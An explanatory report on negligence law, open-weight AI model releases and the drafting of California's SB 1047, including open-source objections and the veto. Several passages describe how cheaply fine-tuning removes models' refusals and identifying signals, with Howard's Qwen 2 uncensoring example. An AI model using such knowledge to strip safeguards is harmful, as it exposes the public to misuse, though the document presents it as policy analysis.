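# Whether a developer who cannot control released AI model weights can still take reasonable care

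## What does a developer give up by releasing weights, and what is reasonable care?

An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine what it does. Anyone who has them can run, copy and change the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and let people use the model over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have made such releases.

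In August 2024, California legislators amended SB 1047, a safety bill for developers of the most expensive AI models, to require "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance". Open-source advocates argued that developers who publish weights cannot vouch for what others build with them. The bill's supporters answered that reasonable care is a standard for developers' conduct and does not require them to guarantee outcomes.

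The dispute involves both the technical question of what happens to a model after strangers download it and the legal question of what negligence law requires of people whose activities put others at risk.

### Weights, fine-tuning and derivatives

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers design its structure, but its weights come from training, which Ramakrishnan describes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The weights start more or less random. A learning algorithm feeds the model an input (such as a sentence with its last word missing), compares the model's output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is slightly closer. It repeats this until the model predicts reliably. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, so, as *Beyond the Binary*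 (2026) notes, publishing them lets other people reuse and adapt it.

Since nobody chose the model's individual weights, a developer cannot simply read its abilities off them and has to test for them, and testing may miss some. A little further training, or some extra software around the model, can considerably improve its performance on a task. Ramakrishnan points out that the most effective ways of drawing out an ability, including a harmful one, may be discovered only after release.

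Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, such as examples of good answers. Developers use it to teach a model skills, like answering legal questions, and to make it refuse requests, like those for help with making weapons. A person who has the weights and modest technical skill can also use fine-tuning to remove those refusals, and researchers have not yet found a safeguard that reliably prevents this.

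The company that trained the model and decided to release it is the original developer, and anyone who changes the model after downloading it is a downstream modifier. A modifier leaves the original model as it was and makes a new copy that differs from it. Such a copy is a derivative, as is an exact duplicate. Many modifiers do useful work, such as adapting a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. But according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), people have fine-tuned many open-weight models specifically to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

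### The hosted model and the downloaded copy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) arranges the ways of sharing a model in seven levels, from a model that nobody outside the company can use to one whose weights, training data and code are all free to download and reuse. The important division, in the middle of the scale, is between letting people use the model through an app or an API (a connection that lets their own software send it requests), which keeps the weights with the developer, and letting them download the weights to their own machines. Many models that the public calls open source are among the least open of those with downloadable weights. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have restrictive licences and come without the training code, so "open-weight" describes them better.

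Both released and hosted models have derivatives. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the fine-tuned version stays on the developer's systems, and the developer can cut off access to it.

Ramakrishnan lists what a developer can do with a hosted model, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to grade access according to a model's capability, has a similar list. Set against the position with a downloaded copy, the two lists come to this:

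| | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can watch for suspicious requests and patterns of use | The developer has no central point from which to watch |
| Suspending users | The developer can limit a user, ask for proof of identity or cut off access | The user needs no account and no permission |
| Correcting faults | One correction reaches everybody | The developer can publish a corrected version, which users may ignore |
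| Controlling modification | The developer can look out for attempts to strip the safeguards, and stop them | Anyone can fine-tune in private |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer can switch it off | Existing copies keep working |

Suppose a company releases a model in March, and in April a doctor notices that it gives the wrong maximum dose for a common painkiller. If the company hosts the model, it can correct the answer or block questions about doses that day. Every user gets the correction, including those who never heard of the problem. If the company has kept records of use, it can also look for people who asked about the drug and warn them.

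If the company published the weights, it can announce the fault and put out a corrected version, but it has no list of the people who have the March version. A pharmacy chain's customer assistant built on that version will go on giving the wrong dose until somebody at the chain reads the announcement and replaces the model. If the chain fine-tuned its copy, it will probably have to repeat that work on the new version. A student who got the March version from a friend may never learn that there was an April one.

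The company also cannot take the March version back. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model from their pages, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse. But a determined person can still obtain a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes several indirect ways for a developer to learn about misuse after releasing a model's weights. The developer can inspect derivatives that people post publicly, study how people abuse comparable hosted systems, and share warnings with other companies. It can also try to embed an identifying signal in the model so that investigators can trace a derivative to its source, although such signals are harder to maintain once the weights are public. These methods can reveal kinds of misuse, but they don't show what a particular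 person is doing on a private machine, and someone who intends serious harm has little reason to post the results.

Hosting also has weaknesses. Users get around the safeguards of hosted models with carefully worded requests, and not every host has the staff to monitor what its customers do. Someone could also steal a hosted model's weights, which would leave the developer in much the same position as if it had released them, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Hosting and releasing weights therefore differ in degree in how well they prevent misuse, but they differ much more in how well they let the developer correct or withdraw a model that turns out to be faulty.

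Developers and users also benefit from open weights. People can run a model on their own devices and keep sensitive data there. Groups that can't afford to train a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars, can build on one that someone else trained. Independent researchers can examine the weights directly, and some safety research generally requires access to them.

The original developer also controls everything before publication: what data to train on, how long to test, who gets access first, and whether to publish at all. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that each step before release matters more because release is irreversible.

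### The four elements of negligence

Tort law sets out when people can claim compensation for wrongful injury. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed many of its principles case by case. Negligence is its most general claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four elements that a plaintiff (the person suing) must ordinarily prove, and gives the example of a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road. Suppose this motorist hits a cyclist and breaks her leg.

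- Duty: the motorist owed other road users reasonable care.
- Breach: looking at the phone fell short of that care.
- Causation: the collision would not have happened if the motorist had been watching the road, and a collision is just the sort of result that a driver could anticipate from not watching.
- Harm: the cyclist has suffered a physical injury, which courts readily recognise. They are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as lost revenue.

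A negligence claim requires all four elements. A motorist who reads messages for ten miles and hits nobody has been careless, but nobody has a negligence claim against him. If a cyclist falls into the path of a motorist who is driving attentively at a sensible speed, and he hits her, her claim fails however badly she is hurt, because he did not breach his duty.

Under California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a plaintiff must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The instruction omits duty because the judge decides whether the defendant owed one. The jury normally decides whether the defendant breached it.

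A companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), defines negligence as a failure to use reasonable care to prevent harm. The jury must decide what "a reasonably careful person would do in the same situation", and a defendant can be negligent by acting or by failing to act. The notes to the instruction quote the California Supreme Court as saying that the standard is the same in every case, but the amount of care it requires rises with the risk. They also cite a definition of negligence as conduct that falls below the legal standard for protecting others against *unreasonable* risk. Some risk therefore remains even when everyone has been careful, and that risk is not in itself evidence of a breach.

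Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) stress in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty does not depend on a contract or a sale, which matters for open-weight developers because they often give their models away and have no dealings with the people a misused copy might injure.

### Liability without carelessness

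Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm no matter how careful he was. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives the example of a neighbour's dog that gets through the fence and damages a car. The neighbour is liable even if the fence was excellent, though the quality of the fence could decide a negligence case.

Courts apply one form of strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much value it has for society. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to add to the list. Courts also typically decline to impose strict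 liability on manufacturers for dangerous objects that have left their control. Loss of control might therefore help a developer who has published weights defend against strict liability, though its effect on a negligence claim may be different.

Products liability, the other candidate, allows people to recover damages from the commercial seller of a defective product, sometimes without proof of carelessness. State courts have not clearly settled whether software is a product, and Ramakrishnan adds that many open-weight releases would fall outside this branch of law anyway, because it covers only commercial sale or distribution. He thinks ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. An open-weight developer in the United States therefore faces a version of the reasonable care standard whether or not any AI statute mentions it.

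### Where the two subjects meet

Courts have decided few cases about general-purpose AI, so how they will apply that standard to it remains uncertain. Van der Merwe and colleagues work through some hypothetical cases. In one, a company releases a powerful system without properly checking how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Such safeguards would have stopped him. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider it plausible that the company is liable, though they warn that some courts might refuse to hear such a claim.

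The breach in that example is easy to see because the company skipped precautions it could have taken. Open-weight release is a harder case. Suppose the company tested the model thoroughly, added the best safeguards available and then published the weights. Someone else removed the safeguards on his own computer, and the criminal used the modified model. The company never knew the modified model existed, and could not have disabled it even if it had known. Bengio and colleagues describe accountability for such harmful modifications as unclear.

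Of the four elements of negligence, harm is the least difficult here, and the judge decides whether the developer owed a duty. The loss of control matters mainly for causation, because other people's decisions come between the release and the injury, and for breach, because the developer had to take nearly all its precautions before publication. The question is whether a developer can meet a standard of care for the consequences of copies it cannot see, change or recall.

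The standard of care depends largely on what counts as "the same situation" in the California instruction. If it means the situation of a developer who has already published the weights, a jury would compare the company with a careful publisher, who tests more because corrections may not reach every copy. But a jury could also start from the moment before publication, when the company could still choose to host the model. The jury would then also have to judge the decision to give up control.

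## What changed when SB 1047 replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care"?

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have added its own rules to the general law of negligence. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, and its version history lists ten sets of amendments between then and September, when the finished text went to Governor Gavin Newsom. Legislators changed the main standard for developers twice in that period, and some drafts contained both old and new wording.

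The bill applied only to "covered models". In the final version, these were models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations) and over $100 million worth of computing power, along with covered models fine-tuned on a very large scale. In June 2024, an Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of that computing power.

### From excluding a possibility to giving reasonable assurance

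The bill as introduced exempted developers from many of its duties if they made a "positive safety determination" about a model. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, a developer could make this determination if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if people could use it to cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and if causing that harm would be significantly more difficult without such a model.

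The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis (2024) for a hearing on 2 April adds that an ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. A developer who could not make the determination had to take precautions before training, including a written safety and security protocol for testing the model and managing its risks.

The words "reasonable assurance" were already in the bill by then, in a different clause. The California Legislature's text of 8 April required the protocol to provide reasonable assurance either that a developer who followed it would neither produce a model with a hazardous capability nor enable others to make a derivative with one, or that the protocol's safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms.

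Later in April, California legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" but kept the requirement to reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. On 5 June, they replaced that requirement, so that a developer who wanted the exemption had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no such capability. They also added a definition stating that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

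The "reasonable assurance" standard was probably easier to satisfy than a requirement to "reasonably exclude" a possibility, which suggests that no serious doubt should remain. Assurance comes in degrees, so a developer can have good grounds for confidence in a model while admitting that the tests may have missed something.

Auditors also use the phrase "reasonable assurance". They aim for reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. International auditing standards describe this as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Auditors must collect enough evidence to make it acceptably unlikely that they will approve accounts that are materially wrong. A competent audit can still miss a fraud, because auditors check samples, make judgements and sometimes deal with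 people who forge documents.

SB 1047's disclaimer about certainty is consistent with the auditing definition, though the bill did not adopt that definition, and both leave room for residual risk. The comparison with auditing is less helpful on evidence, because an auditor examines existing accounts using settled accounting rules, while a developer who wanted the exemption before training had to give assurance about a model that did not exist yet. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of a "perpetual catch-22", in which a company could not test a model without training it and could not train it without the exemption. That overstated the problem, because a company without the exemption could still train its model if it followed the rules on protocols and other precautions.

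### What the bill required by June

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered the bill on 18 June and proposed removing the exemption. All developers of covered models would have to write a protocol and assess their models' risks. The bill kept "reasonable assurance" as the standard for the protocol and its tests.

The committee also rewrote the clause on release, which had required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The committee had looked up "refrain" in a dictionary and worried that the clause arguably asked developers only to try their best not to release such a model, so its amendments replaced the word with a plain prohibition. A July summary of the bill by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described both the ban on release and the protocol that had to provide reasonable assurance.

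### Who asked for the August amendments

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Anthropic wanted the bill to focus more on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused and less on enforcement before harm occurred. The bill came out of the committee in mid-August with substantial amendments, which Wiener said took Anthropic's concerns into account.

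Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, gave the fullest explanation of the new wording in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin wrote that because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers could not foresee every potential harm, "reasonable care" made it clearer that the bill was about testing and reducing risk. It was also the most common standard in existing tort law. Calvin credited the amendments as a whole to conversations with industry, academics and the open-source community, without attributing the phrase to any one of them.

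The amended text followed on 19 August, with further changes on 22 August. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic described the new version as halfway between the original bill and the one it had suggested. It thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. Two days earlier, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had written to the speaker of the Assembly. They acknowledged that the amendments added flexibility and clarity, but still saw substantial problems with the bill's underlying design.

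### The June and final texts compared

The table sets the text that the Assembly committee proposed in June beside the California Legislature's final text.

| | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Must provide reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce a model or derivative with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Must set out measures that, if carried out successfully, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing one |
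| Testing | Specific tests and results that would give reasonable assurance that neither the model nor its derivatives pose such a risk | A testing procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate whether they do |
| Safeguards | Implement reasonable safeguards to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm | Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards to prevent them from causing or materially enabling it |
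| Derivatives | Include copies that someone has fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations | Keep that limit and add a cost threshold of $10 million |
| Attribution | Ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators can trace actions and resulting harms to the model or derivative | Take reasonable care to ensure the same, as far as reasonably possible |
| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk that the model or derivative *can* cause or enable critical harm | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk that it *will* cause or materially enable critical harm |

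The standard for the protocol and the tests changed most. Suppose a company uses the best tests available to check whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the results are unclear. Under the June text, the company would have struggled to show reasonable assurance, because such results do not support much confidence in the model. Under the final text, it could argue that it had taken reasonable care in its testing, although it would still have to decide whether the model was safe enough to release.

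The rules on safeguards changed much less. The bill had required developers to implement "reasonable safeguards" since at least April, and a court might have struggled to distinguish that requirement from one to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. In the attribution rule, legislators added "reasonable care" to a duty that already required only what was reasonably possible.

The June amendments probably made more difference to attribution. The April text required developers to make harms traceable to the model and to "any user responsible". The committee's version required harms to be traceable only to the model or derivative. For a developer who has published weights, identifying the model is usually easier than identifying its user.

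The change from "can" to "will" in the ban on release may also have mattered. Many capable models can in principle help someone cause serious harm. Showing an unreasonable risk that a model will do so is harder, because it depends more directly on how likely the harm is. The phrase "materially enable" narrowed the ban further by excluding cases in which the model made no real difference to the person who did the harm.

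### Derivatives that the developer does not control

In the 8 April text, a derivative was any copy of a model, however much someone had modified it. The 5 June text excluded copies whose fine-tuning took more than 25 percent of the computing power used in the original training. The committee replaced this percentage with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. If fine-tuning exceeded the limit, the copy became a new covered model, and the person who fine-tuned it became its developer. Otherwise, the person who modified the copy had no duties as a developer, and the original developer's duties extended to it.

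The committee itself doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety through modification up to the limit. The limit was almost a third of the computing power that made a model a covered model. By contrast, OpenAI had reported that its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee responded by letting a state agency adjust the limit from 2027 as evidence came in.

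In August legislators added the $10 million threshold, which the agency could not change. Calvin said it further protected the open-source community, since nobody who spent less than that on fine-tuning would count as a developer. Read literally, however, the final definition of a derivative covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap fine-tuning that people use to remove safeguards. This was probably a drafting mistake, because the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which favours the bill, treats any modified version as a derivative, and the testing rules required developers to assess the risks of modifications after training, whatever they cost.

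Legislators limited some duties to derivatives "controlled by the developer". These were the duties to protect models against intruders, to be able to shut them down and to report safety incidents. A developer who had published weights therefore did not need to be able to switch off copies on other people's machines.

The duties on testing, safeguards and attribution have no such limit, nor does the ban on release. The omission looks deliberate, because the words about control appear several times in the same part of the bill. Open-source advocates were objecting to these broader duties when they complained that they could not vouch for what others made.

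### Care over safeguards and the ban on release

The final text had two separate rules for a developer about to release a model. The developer had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards, and was forbidden to release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The *Section-By-Section Summary* gives reasonable care its ordinary meaning in negligence law, and separately defines unreasonable risk as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. Both standards rely on the judgement of a reasonable person, but the duty of care concerns how the developer went about its work, while the ban concerns how much risk comes with the finished model.

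A company might test its model as thoroughly as any competitor, install the best safeguards available and still find that the model could substantially help someone planning a biological attack. The ban could then forbid the release even though the company had taken reasonable care over its safeguards. Another company might skip most of its tests and release a model that turns out too weak to help anyone do serious damage. It would have failed in its duty of care without breaking the ban.

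The ban was in the bill before August and stayed in it, so even after the change to "reasonable care", the bill did not depend entirely on the quality of developers' precautions. But the ban applied only to unreasonable risk, so it did not require developers to eliminate risk. The final text also assumed that some risk would remain after a developer had complied. It required the developer to assess, in a yearly statement to the Attorney General, the risk that following its own protocol might not be enough to prevent critical harm.

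### How a court would have judged reasonable care

The August amendments gave courts four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
- how faithfully the developer had implemented and followed the protocol
- how the protocol, both as written and as carried out, measured up against the protocols of other developers whose models were about as powerful
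- how well and how thoroughly the developer had looked into the risks of critical harm, recorded them, assessed them and dealt with them.

The bill described these considerations as "relevant but not conclusive", so the quality of a developer's protocol could not decide a case by itself. Developers also had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

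All four considerations concern the developer's own work, and a developer could satisfy them without controlling any copy of its model after release. That supports the view that the duty of care was about conduct. But the comparison with developers of "comparably powerful models" was not limited to those who publish weights, so a court could have compared an open-weight developer's protocol with that of a company that hosts its model and can monitor it. The bill also had no similar list for deciding when the risk of releasing a model was unreasonable, so courts would have had less guidance on the ban.

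### When the state could seek penalties

The bill gave the Attorney General the power to sue developers who broke its safety rules, while employees could go to court themselves if a breach of its whistleblower protections harmed them. For most breaches of a developer's duties, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty only if the breach:

- caused death or bodily harm
- damaged property, or involved its theft or misappropriation
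- posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

The harm did not have to be a critical harm. The penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power had cost $200 million, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. These penalties applied only to violations from 2026 onwards.

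Calvin presented the harm requirement as an answer to fears of premature enforcement. Of the August amendments, it most closely matches Anthropic's proposals as the Los Angeles Times reported them. It made these penalties resemble negligence law in one respect. A developer whose carelessness hurt nobody and posed no imminent threat would have broken the law without facing these penalties, much as a motorist who reads his phone but hits nobody faces no negligence claim.

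Even before an injury, the Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction, an order to stop or change what the developer was doing. The final text did not require harm for this, although Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages. The bill left other laws in force, so an injured person could still have brought an ordinary negligence claim.

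### Passage and veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, by 49 votes to 15 according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate, which had approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, passed the final one on 29 August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

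In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the public could get a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. These objections were mainly about which models and uses the state should regulate, and did not settle whether reasonable care was a suitable standard for developers who publish weights. Because the bill never became law, no court had to apply its factors or its ban to an open-weight release.

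After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating the most powerful models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's later bill, SB 53 (*Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

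## Why did open-source advocates say that nobody could vouch for derivatives?

While SB 1047 was before the legislature, open-source advocates argued that a developer who publishes weights cannot foresee every way people will modify the model, stop them from modifying it, trace a harmful act back to it, or shut down or recall the copies. All four claims are largely true of released models. Whether they were good objections to the bill depends on what it required, which changed during the summer of 2024 as legislators rewrote the clauses that advocates were attacking.

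### Foreseeing every modification

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research bodies that Meta and IBM launched in 2023, objected to a rule in an early version of the bill in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. Under that rule, a model had a hazardous capability even if the capability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned it. The alliance argued that developers would find the rule nearly impossible to satisfy because they could not foresee the results of fine-tuning, which "could introduce almost anything to the model".

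A developer can test its own model, but it can't test every model that others might make by fine-tuning it on data the developer has never seen. If someone fine-tunes the model on unpublished laboratory notes, for instance, the new model may output information that no test of the original could have revealed.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, complained that California's AI safety bill would require coders to "predict every possible use of their model" (Brookings, *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, 2024). A group of Caltech researchers called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible". *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) compared models to pen and paper, which people can use to design a cancer drug or write a blackmail note. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, also opposed the bill (Fortune, 2024).

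The bill did not require anyone to predict every use. Brookings points out that when the Caltech researchers wrote their letter, the standard was reasonable assurance, which the bill expressly distinguished from certainty. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who supported the bill, replied similarly to Li in *Dear Fei-Fei*, writing that developers had to put reasonable safeguards in place against a few very serious harms, but did not have to eliminate even those risks.

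The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) narrowed the list of harms further. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing the model.

A developer had to consider a much wider range of modifications, which covered any way of changing what a model could do, such as giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards or combining it with other software. The developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of these changes. The developer therefore had to ask whether someone who added specialist biology data could turn the model into a serious aid to making a biological weapon, but it did not have to anticipate a novelist's writing assistant or a hospital's note-taker. It could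 test for such risks by trying some modifications before release, though it could never try them all.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, three organisations that support open models, asked legislators to reconsider the requirement for tests to give reasonable assurance, especially about derivatives. The August amendments instead required developers to take reasonable care in their testing procedure. This answered the complaint about certainty, but developers still had to work out how many kinds of derivative to test for, and how thoroughly.

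### Preventing modification

The clearest evidence that developers cannot prevent modification came from Howard, who runs the AI lab Answer.AI and helped develop an early method of fine-tuning language models. His example was Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The original model answered that Taiwan had never been a country and that reports of detention camps in Xinjiang were a complete lie.

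Someone else then fine-tuned the model to answer questions without censorship, which took about 0.03 percent of the time spent training Qwen 2. The new version described Taiwan as a sovereign state whose status is disputed, and estimated that a million or more Uyghurs were in detention. Howard concluded that a few hours of fine-tuning on one modest computer can completely change how any model behaves. In June 2024, when he was writing, the bill left the original developer responsible for a copy until somebody had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the original computing power, roughly 800 times what this fine-tuning had used.

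The example is strong evidence that people who modify a model can change what it will output. It is weaker evidence that they can cheaply give it difficult new skills, because answering a political question frankly takes no more skill than evading it. But many safeguards are refusals, so the example is still directly relevant to whether safeguards will last.

Senator Wiener wrote, in an open letter that Howard quotes, that a developer who found an extremely hazardous capability must install reasonable safeguards against mass harm. Howard replied that developers can install safeguards in a system but not in a model. He used "system" to mean a working product such as ChatGPT, where the company can check inputs and outputs. People who download only the weights do not get those checks. Howard therefore wanted legislators to regulate systems in use and leave the release of models alone.

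In *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Brooks (2024) objected to a clause that required developers to implement "administrative, technical, and physical" protections against misuse and modification. Brooks, who was head of public policy at the image-model publisher Stability AI, argued that developers have little control over what others do with an open model.

That clause was narrower than Brooks suggested, because the only derivatives it covered were those the developer controlled. A copy on a stranger's computer, even an unmodified one, was a derivative the developer did not control. His objection applies better to the separate duty to take reasonable care over safeguards, which covered all derivatives.

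The bill's defenders mostly accepted that people can strip safeguards from released models. Brookings reports that a committed person could do this to the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find that a developer who released a dangerous model without restrictions had failed to take reasonable care.

In *Guide to SB 1047*, a commentary on the final bill, Zvi Mowshowitz considered the case where Meta could do nothing to stop people misusing its Llama models. If those people could have caused the same catastrophe by other means, he wrote, Meta would have no problem under the bill. If they could not, and no reasonable precaution by Meta would have prevented it, he thought Meta should solve that problem before releasing the model. He acknowledged that this might hold back open models more than hosted ones, but only to the extent that open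 models were more dangerous.

Howard and Mowshowitz agreed that developers cannot prevent others from modifying a released model. Howard took this as a reason not to regulate release, while Mowshowitz took it as a reason not to release some models.

### Tracing a harmful act to the model

Brooks also objected to the rule on attribution, which he thought would demand "a level of surveillance inconsistent with open release". One advantage of open models is that people can use them without sending private data to another company. He wrote that expecting the developer to trace what these models produced was like asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. Mozilla and its co-signatories also worried that developers of general-purpose tools could not control users without seriously harming their privacy.

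By the time Brooks wrote, on 23 August, the rule concerned only tracing harms to the model or derivative, and no longer to the user. A paper company could do something comparable by watermarking its paper. Anyone who found a threatening letter could then tell which mill had made the sheet, without the mill having to read its customers' letters.

Mowshowitz stressed that the rule did not demand perfect attribution, and contrasted it with another California bill, AB 3211, which he said called for watermarks that were 99 percent reliable. He wrote that the developer did not have to take unreasonable precautions.

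His reply answers the complaint about surveillance, but it also shows how little the rule might have achieved. Criminals might use a modified copy, on their own machines, to write software that disables part of the electricity grid. If their fine-tuning had removed the developer's identifying signal, police who recovered the software would have no way to trace it to the model, even if the developer had complied fully with the rule.

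### Shutting down and recalling copies

The dispute over shutdown was the most heated of the four. In an article for Fortune on 6 August 2024, Li objected to a proposed requirement that developers of large models be able to shut them down completely. She was mainly concerned about people who build on other companies' models. She argued that if they feared the programs they had downloaded might be deleted, they would be "much more hesitant to write code and collaborate" (quoted in CalChamber, 2024). She also warned of a "death knell" for academic AI, because computer science students learn by studying open-weight models.

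Brooks cited Meta's Llama 3 as an example of the practical difficulty. People had downloaded it more than eight million times in the previous month, and no developer could withdraw files from so many computers.

Whether the bill required this depended on its definition of "full shutdown", which legislators rewrote several times:

- Before June, a full shutdown meant stopping the model and all its copies on any computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Read literally, that could have included a stranger who had downloaded the weights.
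- On 5 June, legislators replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, also quotes a new exception for models that people had obtained under a licence they had not individually negotiated. Developers usually release weights under such a licence.
- On 20 June, a new definition limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", but it also listed "a covered model" with no such limit.
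- In August, legislators added "controlled by a developer" to the covered model as well.

Mowshowitz, writing about the August text, said that anyone who still claimed open models could not satisfy the shutdown rule was misinformed or lying. Brookings was more cautious about Li, who had written before the August amendments. The June text already counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the better reading was that developers did not have to shut down copies outside their control. But the text also referred to "a covered model" without qualification, which gave a careful lawyer some reason to doubt that reading. Li's criticism was therefore defensible when she published it but out of date about two weeks later.

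The August amendment fully resolved the legal objection, but it could not make released models easier to switch off. Mowshowitz called the exemption a free pass from an important safety requirement and worried about what would happen if people urgently needed to stop a model whose weights were public.

A separate rule might still have affected some downloaded copies. Operators of large computing clusters had to be able to shut down the resources that a customer was using to train or run models. This applied only when the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. A student experimenting with downloaded weights would have used far less.

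### What the $10 million threshold did

Supporters often answered complaints about open source by pointing to the bill's cost thresholds. According to Fortune (2024), Wiener stressed that the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one. He was broadly right about which model developers had duties, but when someone spent less than $10 million modifying a model, the original developer's duties still covered the modified copy. Mowshowitz and the bill's critics both read it this way, despite the apparent drafting mistake in its definition of a derivative.

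Suppose a company trains a covered model and publishes its weights, and three people or companies fine-tune their copies:

| Modifier | Modifier's duties as a developer | Does the original developer's duty include the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist spends $50 removing the model's refusals | None | Yes |
| A hospital group spends $2 million adapting the model to medical records | None | Yes |
| A software company spends $15 million and uses more than 3 × 10^25 operations | All the duties of a developer of a covered model | No, it is a new covered model |

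The hobbyist and the hospital group would still owe other people reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, and the bill did not make the original developer automatically liable for what they did. According to the *Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the person who caused the harm could have done so without the developer's activities.

There was a reasonable case for this arrangement. Brookings describes a real problem with the 16 May version, which let a company alter someone else's model indefinitely without becoming responsible for it. A threshold relieved the original developer of responsibility for the most extensive modifications. Mowshowitz argued in June that below the threshold the original developer had done most of the work and should bear the consequences. He thought that if any fine-tuning transferred responsibility, the result would be much like having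 no rules for open models, because developers could add safeguards that others could trivially undo.

The threshold looked less generous to the original developer. Brooks complained that a developer would have to guarantee that its model could not cause $500 million of losses, even after "sophisticated bad actors" had spent $10 million modifying it. He exaggerated the standard, since the bill required only reasonable care. He also simplified the harms, since losses that large counted mainly when they resulted from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them.

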